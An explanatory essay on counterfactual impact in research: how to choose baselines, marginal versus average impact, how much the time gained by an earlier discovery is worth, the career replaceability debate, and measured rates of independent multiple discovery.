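# Counterfactual impact and the attribution of research progress to individuals

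## What it means to ask what would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual impact of an action or a person is the value of the world with that action or person minus the value it would have had without them. Evaluators of government programmes use the idea to find out whether a policy worked. Effective altruists, whose movement looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money, apply it to charities and careers. For a piece of research, the question is whether somebody else would have found the same thing, and how much later.

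As a formula:

counterfactual impact = V(actual world) − V(baseline)

V is value, on whatever scale one has chosen, and the baseline is the alternative history used for comparison, including everything other people would have done in it. Many mistakes come from subtracting a person's work from the world and forgetting that others would have taken up that work.

Suppose researcher A publishes a result this year, and researcher B, who works on the same problem in another laboratory and knows nothing of A's progress, would have published the same result four years from now. A did find the result, but B would still have published it without A. A therefore added four years (the "time gained") rather than the result itself.

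### Choosing the baseline

"The world without A" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the result is worth 10 units of benefit for each year people have it, and ignore what B does with the time that A's publication frees. If A had never entered the field, B would have published in year four, so A's impact is 40. If A would instead have worked on a different problem and produced something worth 25 that nobody else would have produced, A's decision to work on this problem made a difference of only 15. If nobody had worked on the problem, and the result had turned up by accident after twenty years, the difference would be 200, but that is the impact of the whole project, not of A.

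All of these calculations are correct, but they suit different people. A historian might want the 40, A needs the 15 when choosing a topic, and a funder needs the 200 when deciding whether the field should exist. The error is to calculate one and quote it as another, usually with a flattering result.

Historians meet the same ambiguity. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed starlight bending around the sun during an eclipse, as Einstein's theory predicted. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German science after the war, which gave him an unusual reason to care about a German-speaking physicist's theory. Would anyone have made the observation in 1919 if he had not been a Quaker? Futures of Science's *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the answer depends on what replaces the Quakerism. History would have gone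 very differently if Eddington had followed another religion than if he had lost his faith in humanity. The essay recommends what the philosopher James Woodward calls a "surgical intervention", which means changing that one fact, leaving the other relevant factors alone, and not asking how the change could really have come about. This is a good rule for explaining the past, but it is less useful to A, who needs to know what the realistic alternative is.

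In development aid, "baseline" usually means the conditions that exist before an intervention begins, as the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines it, rather than what would have happened without the intervention. Comparing before with after can give the wrong answer even about the direction of an effect. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours gives an example in its article *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*. Scared Straight was an American programme meant to keep children out of crime. Crime rates fell among the participants, which made the programme look like a success, but they fell more slowly than among children who had not taken part, so the programme increased crime compared with what would have happened otherwise.

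### Only one history happens

Nobody ever sees the baseline. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its standard form. Let u be a single unit, such as one schoolchild, t a treatment, such as a new arithmetic course, and c the alternative, the ordinary course. The child has two potential test scores, Y_t(u) after the new course and Y_c(u) after the ordinary one. The effect of the new course on that child is the difference:

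Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

A child who spends the year on one course cannot also spend it on the other, so one of the two scores can never be observed, however much other data we collect about that child. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

He described two ways round it, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that a unit stays the same from one moment to the next. Flick a light switch, see the lamp come on, flick it back, and you will reasonably believe you have seen both outcomes. This works if the room would have stayed dark without you and if the earlier flick left no trace. The other way gives up on the single unit and settles for an average over many:

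average effect = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

Here E is the mean over the whole population. Treated units provide an estimate of the first mean, and untreated units provide an estimate of the second. A randomised trial assigns the treatment at random. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, explains that random allocation deals with both the factors evaluators know about and those they don't, so they can attribute the measured difference to the treatment.

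We cannot learn what would have happened without a single discovery by reversing it or by averaging over many cases. Once researcher A has published a result, withdrawing it would not show what researcher B would have done without it, because B has already read it. We also have no set of cases to average over, because a given thing is discovered for the first time only once. A funder could award grants by lottery among several hundred applicants and learn what a grant does on average, but would still not know whether any particular finding from those grants would have been made without the money.

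The remaining option is to investigate the single case, looking at B's notebooks and drafts, the state of the field, and who else had the right equipment. Evaluators have formal methods for this. In process tracing, for instance, they propose a mechanism by which the cause produced the outcome and test it against the evidence and rival explanations. According to the UK government's guidance, such methods can support a causal claim but don't give a precise size for the effect. An evaluator might therefore have good reason to think that B was close, but little basis for estimating four years rather than two or seven.

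Some historians dismiss counterfactual questions as a parlour game. Futures of Science argues in response that causal explanation depends on counterfactuals, so a historian who explains why anything happened has already made a claim about what would have happened otherwise. This seems right, but it shows only that such claims are unavoidable, and any particular one may still be badly supported.

### Cause, credit, difference and the next decision

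People who argue about the importance of a discovery are often answering different questions.

A's work caused the result. B's unfinished manuscript played no part in the events that led to the publication, and its existence does not make A any less the cause. In a starker case from the 80,000 Hours article, a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim with CPR, but damages their spine through lack of training. The paramedics would have brought about a full recovery, so although the bystander caused the revival, the difference the bystander made was the spinal injury.

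Attribution means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to a person or organisation, and it usually starts from causes of this kind. The OECD defines it as ascribing a causal link between observed changes and a particular intervention, and adds that the intervention need not be their only cause. So one can attribute the result to A without claiming that it would never have existed otherwise.

Credit is the recognition a person receives. If researcher A publishes a result first, A gets the credit, and researcher B may get none, even if B had finished most of the same work. A scientific community can have sensible reasons for assigning credit this way, such as encouraging people to publish quickly, but the rule does not measure how much either researcher changed the world.

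A's counterfactual impact is the difference A made. It is not zero just because someone else would have done the work anyway. Evaluators use the term additionality for what an intervention adds to what would have happened otherwise. The OECD's definition covers results that are larger, better or quicker as well as results that would not have occurred at all, so getting a result four years sooner counts.

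What A should do next is another question, and the past does little to answer it. It depends on the options A has now and on what B and everyone else are about to do. A researcher whose last result came twenty years ahead of any rival may since have attracted many able competitors, in which case the best move could be to leave the problem to them.

People also confuse the impact expected before the work with the impact estimated afterwards. Suppose that A, on starting work, is confident of succeeding but knows little about B. As far as A can tell, B is equally likely to have the result in four years or to fail, leaving the world to wait twenty. In the units used above, A's expected impact is half of 40 plus half of 200, or 120. Afterwards B's nearly finished manuscript comes to light, and the estimate drops to 40. The figure of 120 was still right for the decision, given what A could know,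 but 40 is the better estimate of what the decision achieved. A funder who marks A down for B's unforeseeable progress is therefore penalising A for bad luck.

Judgements made after the event are also subject to hindsight bias, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein*, describes as the judgement that whatever happened was bound to happen. Once a result is in the textbooks, it is hard to remember that it ever looked doubtful, and if a discovery seems inevitable, its discoverer seems to have contributed little.

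### Marginal impact, average impact and the doctor

Suppose ten researchers produce work worth 100 units a year, and an eleventh joins and raises the total to 103. The average impact, the total divided by the number of people, is now a little over 9, but the marginal impact, what the extra person added, is 3. The marginal impact can also be higher than the average. If the ten had lacked a statistician and the newcomer was one, the total might have risen to 150. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal impact, although the average is easier to calculate from published totals.

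Thinking at the margin comes from economics. Programme evaluation supplied the comparison with a world without the programme, which the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls the counterfactual. Effective altruists applied both ideas to individual lives. The best-known statement of this approach is in *Doing Good Better* (2015) by William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders. He measures the good a person achieves by how far the results of their actions differ from "what would have happened anyway". On this view, it does not matter who does the good, so long as somebody does it.

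The standard example is Gregory Lewis, a doctor who wanted to know how many lives a British doctor saves. Pablo Stafforini interviewed him in *How can doctors do the most good?* as research for MacAskill's book. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* begins with the average per doctor. It uses an estimate that medical care gives each person about five extra years of life and relieves poor health during another five, which it values together at 6.25 years of healthy life. That is 6,250 healthy years per 1,000 people. Britain has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so each doctor's share is roughly 2,100 healthy years over a career. Counting 30 healthy years as one life, each doctor saves about 70 lives.

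The marginal figure is far lower. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* compares countries and finds that the burden of disease falls steeply as a country gets its first 50 doctors per 100,000 people, then hardly at all. Britain, with 300, is well past that point. One more doctor there is associated with a total gain of about five healthy years annually across those 100,000 people, or 200 over a forty-year career, which is about seven lives. When a doctor leaves, the remaining doctors take over the most urgent patients and drop some of their least urgent work.

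Rich countries have more doctors, but their people are also healthier for other reasons. Allowing for this roughly halves the estimate, which is then not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lewis would then divide by at least two because nurses and other staff also provide care, and by at least two again because another applicant would have filled the doctor's place at medical school. The final guess is one or two lives per career, which looks a little generous because halving the estimate twice more leaves less than one.

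Those last two corrections are of different kinds. The argument about nurses, as Lewis puts it, is about who can take credit for medical care, and sharing out credit does not change what happens when one more doctor arrives. Nurses affect the marginal figure only if countries with more doctors also have more nurses, so that the figure for doctors includes some of the nurses' effect. That may well be so, but it would not show that the correction should be a half. The argument about medical school changes the baseline, because removing an applicant, unlike removing a practising doctor, lets someone else take the place and leaves the number of doctors the same. An earlier version, *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015), treated these effects separately, as diminishing returns and replaceability.

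MacAskill used the same reasoning to compare careers, as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan explains in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of his book. In his comparison, a doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives, but a replacement would have saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for forty years to buy mosquito nets, at $3,400 per life saved, would save around 580 lives that nobody else would have saved. But the financier's figure holds only if no other donor would have paid for the same nets.

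MacAskill had also argued that a philanthropic banker does no extra harm, because someone else would take the job and do the harm anyway. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 MacAskill and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours had backed away from this argument. There was good economic reason to think that a person who goes into banking adds to the number of bankers, instead of just taking a job someone else would have had.

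## Replaceability and the value of an earlier result

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. For a discovery, it depends largely on how much later someone else would have made it. A bank that loses one applicant can usually hire another within weeks, but a research problem may go unsolved for years until someone else is able to solve it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point bluntly in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. The last chapter, "Crunch time", opens with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important but didn't. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) expects his colleagues to be angry about this, but quotes the passage at length and defends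 it.

Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is "the value of having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been". A mathematician who solves a famous problem shows great skill, but if someone else would soon have solved it, the world has probably gained little. Bostrom allows that even a slightly earlier answer can be immensely valuable if people use it immediately. But if they use it to support further theory, it has that value only if the theory is itself important and urgent.

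Bostrom concluded that some of the best minds should work on urgent questions, such as how to keep advanced AI under control, and leave less urgent ones to better-equipped successors, human or machine. *Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, describes this as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless ones. Bostrom said only that a few more people might move, not that nobody should do pure mathematics.

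Haggstrom rejects the objection that the value of mathematics lies in people working it out for themselves. Few people besides mathematicians can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he argues, and taxpayers would hardly fund such work for mathematicians' enjoyment. One of his readers answered that mathematicians are after understanding, and that theorems are a by-product. That is a fair point about what to count as the result, but understanding can also come earlier or later.

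Economists who study patents make a similar distinction. Shapiro (2008), in *Patent Reform*, distinguishes between what society gains from an invention and what it gains from a particular inventor. If Party A invents something and Party B later invents it independently, A's contribution includes the gains before B invented it, but not those from B's own use of the invention.

### The formula

Suppose A publishes a result today that brings a benefit b every year from now on. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. Anyone who credits A with the result for ever will add up the whole stream:

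naive value = ∫₀^∞ b e^(−rt) dt = b/r

Now suppose that, without A, other people would find the result at a constant yearly rate λ. The probability that they still lack it after t years is e^(−λt). Only in that case does A's work make a difference to the benefit in year t, so we multiply by this probability:

counterfactual value = ∫₀^∞ b e^(−rt) e^(−λt) dt = b/(r + λ)

Other researchers therefore have the same effect as a higher discount rate. Dividing the counterfactual value by the naive one gives the share that survives:

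surviving share = r/(r + λ)

The average wait for someone else to find the result is 1/λ. At a discount rate of 3%, the naive value is about 33 years of benefit, and the formula reduces it as follows.

| Rate λ | Average wait | Value in years of benefit, r = 3% | Surviving share, r = 3% | Surviving share, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 25.0 | 75% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 40 years | 18.2 | 55% | 29% |
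| 5% | 20 years | 12.5 | 38% | 17% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7.7 | 23% | 9% |
| 25% | 4 years | 3.6 | 11% | 4% |

For a more patient person, with a discount rate of 1% rather than 3%, the surviving share in the last column is smaller, but the discovery is worth more. With λ at 10%, its counterfactual value rises from 7.7 to 9.1 years of benefit. The share is smaller because the naive value rises proportionally more, from 33 years to 100. With no discounting, the counterfactual value is b/λ, the yearly benefit times the average wait.

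Funders can use the same idea. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) applies it to nuclear fusion, using rough figures of $5 billion a year in research spending and $1 trillion a year in benefits. At that level of spending, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by about six thousandths of a second, which is worth $200. Cotton-Barratt's estimate is only $22, because he gives success a 50% chance and expects annual spending to have grown by the time fusion is solved, so an extra dollar would bring the solution forward by less.

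### Testing the assumptions

The rate λ may not be constant. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the solution is equally likely, as seen from today, to come in any year up to some limit. If it is certain to come, the rate must rise as the remaining years run out. This makes little difference when others are close to the result. With a discount rate of 3% and an average wait of ten years, the surviving share is 23% at a constant rate, 25% if the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next twenty years, and 26% if others will find the result in exactly ten years. The differences are larger for long waits. With an average wait of forty years, the share is 55% at a constant rate and 70% if the date is certain.

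A young field can also become crowded. Suppose λ is 2.5% for ten years and 10% after that. A's result is then worth about 12 years of benefit. Assuming that the early rate would last gives 18 years, which overstates A's impact by half. Shapiro expects independent invention to be most common where public knowledge is advancing quickly and many small improvements are "in the air".

Some discoveries seem to have had no close rival. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* contrasts the discovery of oxygen, made by Carl Wilhelm Scheele in 1772 and independently by Joseph Priestley in 1774, with the work of Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. In the essay's view, linguists would have gone without those tools for a long time if Montague had not supplied them.

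We usually don't know λ, and putting an average rate into the formula is a mistake because it gives too little weight to the chance that nobody else was close. If rates of 2.5% and 10% are equally likely, the average surviving share is 39%, but the share at the midpoint rate of 6.25% is only 32%.

A's presence can also change the rate. Rivals may have stayed away because they knew A was working on the problem, or A's early papers may have drawn them in. The formula uses the rate without A, but we can observe only the rate with A. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other funding doesn't respond, and admits that this could be wrong in either direction.

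The benefit b may not start at once either. Another of Haggstrom's readers gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a piece of algebra about a century old on which Google's early search engine relied. Fifty years' delay in finding the theorem would have made no difference to Google, the reader argued, but two hundred would have. If a result has no use for the first d years, others have all that time to find it, and the surviving share falls to:

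r/(r + λ) × e^(−λd)

If r is 3%, λ is 2.5% and the use is fifty years away, 16% of the value survives instead of 55%. The reader instead concluded that nobody can predict when a result will be needed. Haggstrom agreed that such predictions are extremely hard, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems anyway.

So far B's version has been as good as A's. Shapiro notes that rivals may in practice make slightly different discoveries, and would reward each for what is distinctive in theirs but not for what they have in common. Suppose the later version would have brought in only b′ a year, and that whichever version comes first becomes permanent. The value of A's work is then:

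b/(r + λ) + (b − b′)/r × λ/(r + λ)

The second term is the lasting difference in quality, discounted because it begins only when others would have reached the result. With r at 3% and λ at 10%, a later version that is 10% worse raises A's surviving share from 23% to 31%. The term is negative if the later version would have been better. If it would have been 30% better, A's impact is zero, and if it would have been better still, A did harm by getting there first and leading the field to adopt the worse version. Small differences in quality can therefore matter as much as years of priority if they last, but often they don't, because people improve on whichever version they have.

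The calculation changes when a result is valuable only if it is ready by a date D years away. Cotton-Barratt's example is a cipher that someone wants to break to read a single message, with no later use for the technique. A then makes a difference only if nobody else would have found the result by the deadline, so the surviving share of its value is e^(−λD). With λ at 10%, that is 61% for a deadline five years away and 14% for one twenty years away. The share for a permanent stream of benefits is 23%, so a deadline makes A less replaceable only if it falls within about fifteen years.

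Bostrom's own deadline is the arrival of machines that outperform people, and nobody knows when that will be. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) argues that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive favours working on it early, other things being equal. More people will probably work on the risk later, and extra work brings diminishing returns. Those later researchers will have time to do what today's researcher did if the danger comes late, but not if it comes early.

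The formula also assumes that sooner is better. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) questions this for progress as a whole. If science, technology and everything else moved a year ahead, the effect would depend on how humanity ends. If it ends on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, people swap a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final, presumably higher, quality. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through a fatal invention, the end comes a year sooner and humanity loses a year. Models that run to infinity, like the integrals above, leave out this possibility. A single discovery doesn't move everything forward, so in practice the value of making it earlier depends partly on what else it speeds up.

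### What A gives up and what B does next

In the earlier example, A published a result worth 10 units a year four years before B would have, so the time gained was worth 40. (Discounting at 3% would reduce that to about 38.) A's choice of problem has two further effects. A gives up other work, and B, on reading A's paper, is free to do something else:

effect of A's choice = value of time gained − what A would otherwise have added + what B adds once free

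A's alternative was a project worth 25 that nobody else would have done, which reduces the effect to 15. If B spends the four years on a project worth 12 that would otherwise never have happened, the effect rises to 27. If B instead takes up the project A gave up and does it equally well, the effect is 40 again, because the world gets both results, one of them four years sooner. If B becomes discouraged and does nothing useful, the effect stays at 15.

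B's earlier work on the problem may still be useful. A commenter on the essay about oxygen and Montague argues that a rival who was close to the same result can understand it as soon as it is published and start building on it. This makes the time B saves more valuable.

The effects may extend beyond B. B's new project might be one that a third researcher, C, would have finished a few years later, so C is now free too, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". If everybody moves on to the next most useful problem, the chain ends with a project that nobody would otherwise have had time for. One more researcher then means that results along the chain arrive earlier and that one more marginal project gets done somewhere. That project is the counterpart of the least urgent work that the doctors drop when a colleague leaves.

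Cotton-Barratt includes freed resources in his model and multiplies them by a factor for how well other people will use them. He suggests 0.8 for money that would have gone to a malaria vaccine. After trying plausible values, he thinks the freed-resources term will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. It matters most when a solution is likely to come fairly soon, and can perhaps be ignored when the benefit is large but may be far off. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds that the people you displace will pursue their own goals, which may differ substantially from yours. If B leaves a vaccine for a project that A thinks is worthless, A should count B's freed time as worth nothing.

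### The argument over careers

Most of the debate about replaceability has been about jobs. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post, makes much the same case for the philanthropic banker as MacAskill did, and adds that the person who would otherwise take the job would probably care less about ethics. But it concludes only that the harm is smaller than it looks, not that it is zero. It also mentions the chain of displaced workers, but says the effects of this are probably small in such a competitive field.

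MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, used the argument to support earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week at a charity. Her replacement would save nine, so by taking the job she would save only one extra life a week. If she becomes a donor instead, nearly all of her giving is extra, because the person who would otherwise have had her job would have given little.

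According to a footnote, replacement can be considerably more complex, but this does not affect the basic philosophical point. It can, however, affect the number a great deal. If the person Sophie displaces takes another job and saves six lives a week that nobody else would have saved, Sophie's difference is seven, not one.

The programmer and blogger Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, attacked the assumption that there would be a replacement at all. Some firms, including the trading company Jane Street, hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of places, so turning down their offer leaves them one person short. In ordinary labour markets, he pointed out, the answer depends on supply and demand. An extra applicant lowers wages slightly, which leads employers to hire a little more and some other workers to go elsewhere. The number of extra jobs is:

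e_d/(e_s + e_d)

Here e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers and workers respond to wages. If both groups respond equally, one more applicant creates half a job. Kuhn added that hiring is so opaque that outsiders can rarely work out what would have happened otherwise.

Paul Christiano, who later applied reasoning about timing to his own AI safety research, agreed in the comments that many people were misusing the idea of replaceability, but he did not accept that firms like Jane Street are an exception to it. He argued that these firms set their hiring standard partly by how crowded the whole sector is, so each new recruit should eventually raise the bar for others. He also saw no reason why people who don't know how a firm hires should assume that each recruit adds a full extra job, instead of using the ordinary economic estimate.

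80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* roughly estimates how many jobs one more applicant adds in different careers. The number is almost zero where there is a fixed quota, as in British medical schools. It is probably less than half in banking and consultancy, because people move easily in and out of them. It may be between a half and one in charities, because their staff strongly prefer that kind of work and few leave when pay falls. It is close to one for very specialised posts, such as those at the charity evaluator GiveWell. These are educated guesses, because economists have few estimates of how individual industries respond.

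A year later, 80,000 Hours formally retreated from its earlier position in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article gives three reasons why people in a job may matter more than the simple argument implies. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it chose is probably better than the runner-up, sometimes by a wide margin. And the runner-up goes on to do something useful elsewhere. Even if only half of the apparent impact is real, half of a large benefit or harm is still large. The article adds that most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their results forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway.

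80,000 Hours kept the central distinction between what people do directly and the difference they make, and still thought it gave some support to earning to give. But it apologised for oversimplifying, and worried that it had put people off jobs in high-impact organisations. Replying to Kuhn, Todd had written that 80,000 Hours had never told people that their direct impact in a harmful career was zero. But in the 2015 article, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had at times suggested that direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

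The revision is convincing, but it covers only half of the problem for a research job. Someone else might fill A's post and make the discovery there, or a rival might make it in another laboratory. Suppose rivals would find the result at a rate of 5% a year, and the second-choice candidate for A's post would add another 5%. With a discount rate of 3%, A's result is worth 12.5 years of benefit compared with an empty post, but only 7.7 compared with the second choice. The 2015 article advises applicants to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. The answer might settle whether the post would stay empty, but the employer is unlikely to know how close the rivals are.

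## How often someone else would have made the discovery

The value of finding a result earlier depends on λ, the yearly rate at which other people would otherwise have found it. The oldest evidence about that rate comes from lists of multiple discoveries, which are findings that two or more people make independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected nearly 150 cases. The usual example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. Ogburn and Thomas thought such cases showed that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once the knowledge it needs is in place.

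In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for more than one person to make the same discovery independently. He and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 of these multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and a few had as many as nine. Merton thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had others if news of the discovery had not reached rivals and stopped them.

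Neither collection can be used to estimate how common multiple discovery is, because neither includes the discoveries that only one person made. A list of 264 multiples would cover more than half of 500 discoveries but only about 0.03% of a million. The lists also favour famous discoveries, because historians search old notebooks for people who anticipated Darwin but not for people who anticipated a routine paper.

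One can try to get a rate out of Merton's numbers anyway. Suppose every discovery has the same expected number of independent discoverers, m, and the actual number varies by chance. The probability of exactly k discoverers is then:

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

If the number of people who make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be m/3. Merton counted 51 triples and 179 doubles, so m is about 0.85, which would mean that 37% of all discoveries are multiples. But the ratio of quadruples to triples should be m/4, and his 17 quadruples and 51 triples make m about 1.33. The two estimates disagree because his list has more discoveries with many discoverers than a single value of m predicts. Some ideas evidently attract far more people than others, so estimating the rate for ordinary discoveries requires a count that includes them.

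### Counting the discoveries with one author

The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently. In the earliest, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, and the risk is the same throughout, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. At that rate, a scientist with forty projects would have a 64% chance of being beaten to at least one result, which fits the 63% figure quite well.

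Surveys rely on people's memories and on their own idea of what counts as the same result. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found better records in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. This archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams each deposit the same structure before the other's becomes public, neither can have copied it from the archive. Hill and Stein call this a race, and they found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects, or 5%.

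Clancy's figure, from a 2020 version of this research, is 2.9% of proteins. Most of the difference arises because a race between two teams counts as two projects but only one discovery. If we count each race in the 2025 data once, about 2.5% of the discoveries were multiples.

Painter and colleagues tried another method in evolutionary medicine, a field that borrows many ideas from other fields. They looked for technical words that first appeared in its papers between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in a later year. Of 3,488 such words, 197, or 5.6%, appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Sometimes one author had used a new word twice, so Clancy suggests 2 to 3% as a plausible rate, though this is a guess. Two people can also adopt the same word without having the same idea.

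Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same bracket, which suggests that they regard the two as one finding. He found 10,927 pairs, or one for about every 2,700 papers. But a pair qualifies only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three articles citing both is available. Clancy doesn't know how many papers in the database meet these conditions, so the count isn't a reliable measure of how often two papers report the same finding.

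The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013, the right to a patent belonged to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided between them through a procedure called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a rate of 0.02%, even counting every dispute as a genuine case of double invention.

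Patent records can also produce a figure several hundred times as high. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such objections were serious enough to block the application, which means that others reinvented up to 8% of patented inventions within about a decade. This could be too high, because some later applicants had probably seen the earlier invention and were trying to patent a variation, or too low, because other inventors will have found the patent and given up.

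A patent interference involves only rivals who claim the same invention at nearly the same time, while the 8% figure includes looser matches over a ten-year period. A rate of multiple discovery means little unless we know how similar the rival work had to be and how soon it had to appear.

### From near-ties to the next twenty years

We want to know whether someone else would have made the discovery eventually, and near-ties show only the rivals who had almost finished. Clancy gets from one to the other with a simple assumption. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the idea during that year is p. The researcher now drops the project, and the chance stays at p in every later year. The probability that nobody has published the idea after n years is:

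(1 − p)^n

If p is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody publishes the discovery within twenty years. The table also includes a rate of 0.8% a year, equivalent to 8% a decade, and two other rates that Clancy considers.

| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Nobody after 10 years | Nobody after 20 years | Nobody after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
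| 0.8% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

If a project takes two years, the same 2 to 3% risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance that nobody else would make the discovery for twenty years rises to between 74 and 82%.

The weakest step is turning the measured rate into a yearly one. In the protein data, a rival counts only if it deposits its structure in the few months before the winner's becomes public. A 2.5% chance in four months is about 7% a year. If that rate continued, the chance that no rival would appear for twenty years would be only 22%. If the window were two months instead of four, that chance would be 5%, and if it were six months, 36%. Read this way, the best data in Clancy's review suggest much more redundancy than he infers from them.

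The counts also miss rivals who gave up or changed direction. Hill and Stein point out that scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first, which leaves no paper to count. They also looked at teams that had done their first experiments, but had not yet deposited a structure, when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later in the process, and they tended to add further structures and write more about what the protein does. Their papers don't look like duplicates, but they might have reported the original discovery if the rival had not published.

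Other potential rivals never start work on the problem. Researchers greatly overestimate both the risk of losing a race and how many fewer citations the losing paper will get. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of losing between submission and publication at 27%, but the rate in the records was 3%. They expected the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but it actually got 21% fewer. Researchers with these fears have good reason to avoid a problem if they know that a strong team is working on it.

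Unknown teams have the most to fear from competition. When a prestigious laboratory beats an unknown one to a discovery, it gets 65% of the citations that go to the two papers, but when the unknown laboratory wins, it gets only 46%. The better known researcher A is, therefore, the more potential replacements A may have scared away, and the less we can learn from A's visible competition about what would have happened without A. This effect may well be stronger in more open fields, because structural biologists are secretive and often don't know who else is working on a protein.

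Averaging over easy and hard ideas causes an error in the other direction, as it did for the surviving share. Suppose one idea in ten faces a 20% yearly chance of publication by someone else, and the rest face 1%. With the average chance of 2.9%, Clancy's formula gives 56% of the ideas still unpublished after twenty years. The actual share would be 74%, because the ideas with a 20% chance account for most of the average and nearly all of them appear early.

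Clancy warns that the chance of someone else making a missing discovery may change over time. It could rise as related results make the discovery easier to see, or fall as the field loses interest. Given this uncertainty, between a fifth and four fifths of ordinary results might still be missing after twenty years. Even a fifth is hard to reconcile with Merton's view that other people were already working towards nearly every discovery.

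### Important in advance or only in hindsight

Ideas known to be important attract more teams. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would get, using only facts that researchers could know before starting, such as the number of earlier papers on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that randomly varied how promising a project appeared, and the researchers who took part expected more competition for the more promising projects.

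Other evidence in Clancy's review also suggests that important ideas are more likely to be discovered by more than one team. Proteins that two teams solved independently got 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for proteins solved by one team. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to publication at some point, even after allowing for the number of papers they had written. Clancy therefore supposes that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being published each year, instead of 2 to 3%, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years.

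The 10% is an illustration, and the evidence that the rate is above 2.5% is stronger than the evidence that it is as high as 10%. Raising a 2.5% rate by 60% gives only 4%, at which the chance of a twenty-year gap is still 44%. But comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th leaves out the most popular problems. The busiest group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one.

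Competition also affects the quality of the result. Teams finished high-potential structures more than two months faster than low-potential ones, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein attribute this mainly to the rush to publish first, since the pattern was weaker among federally funded groups that care less about priority. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, and repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000. When many teams compete, the winner may bring the result forward by a few months but leave the field with a worse version than a less hurried team would have produced.

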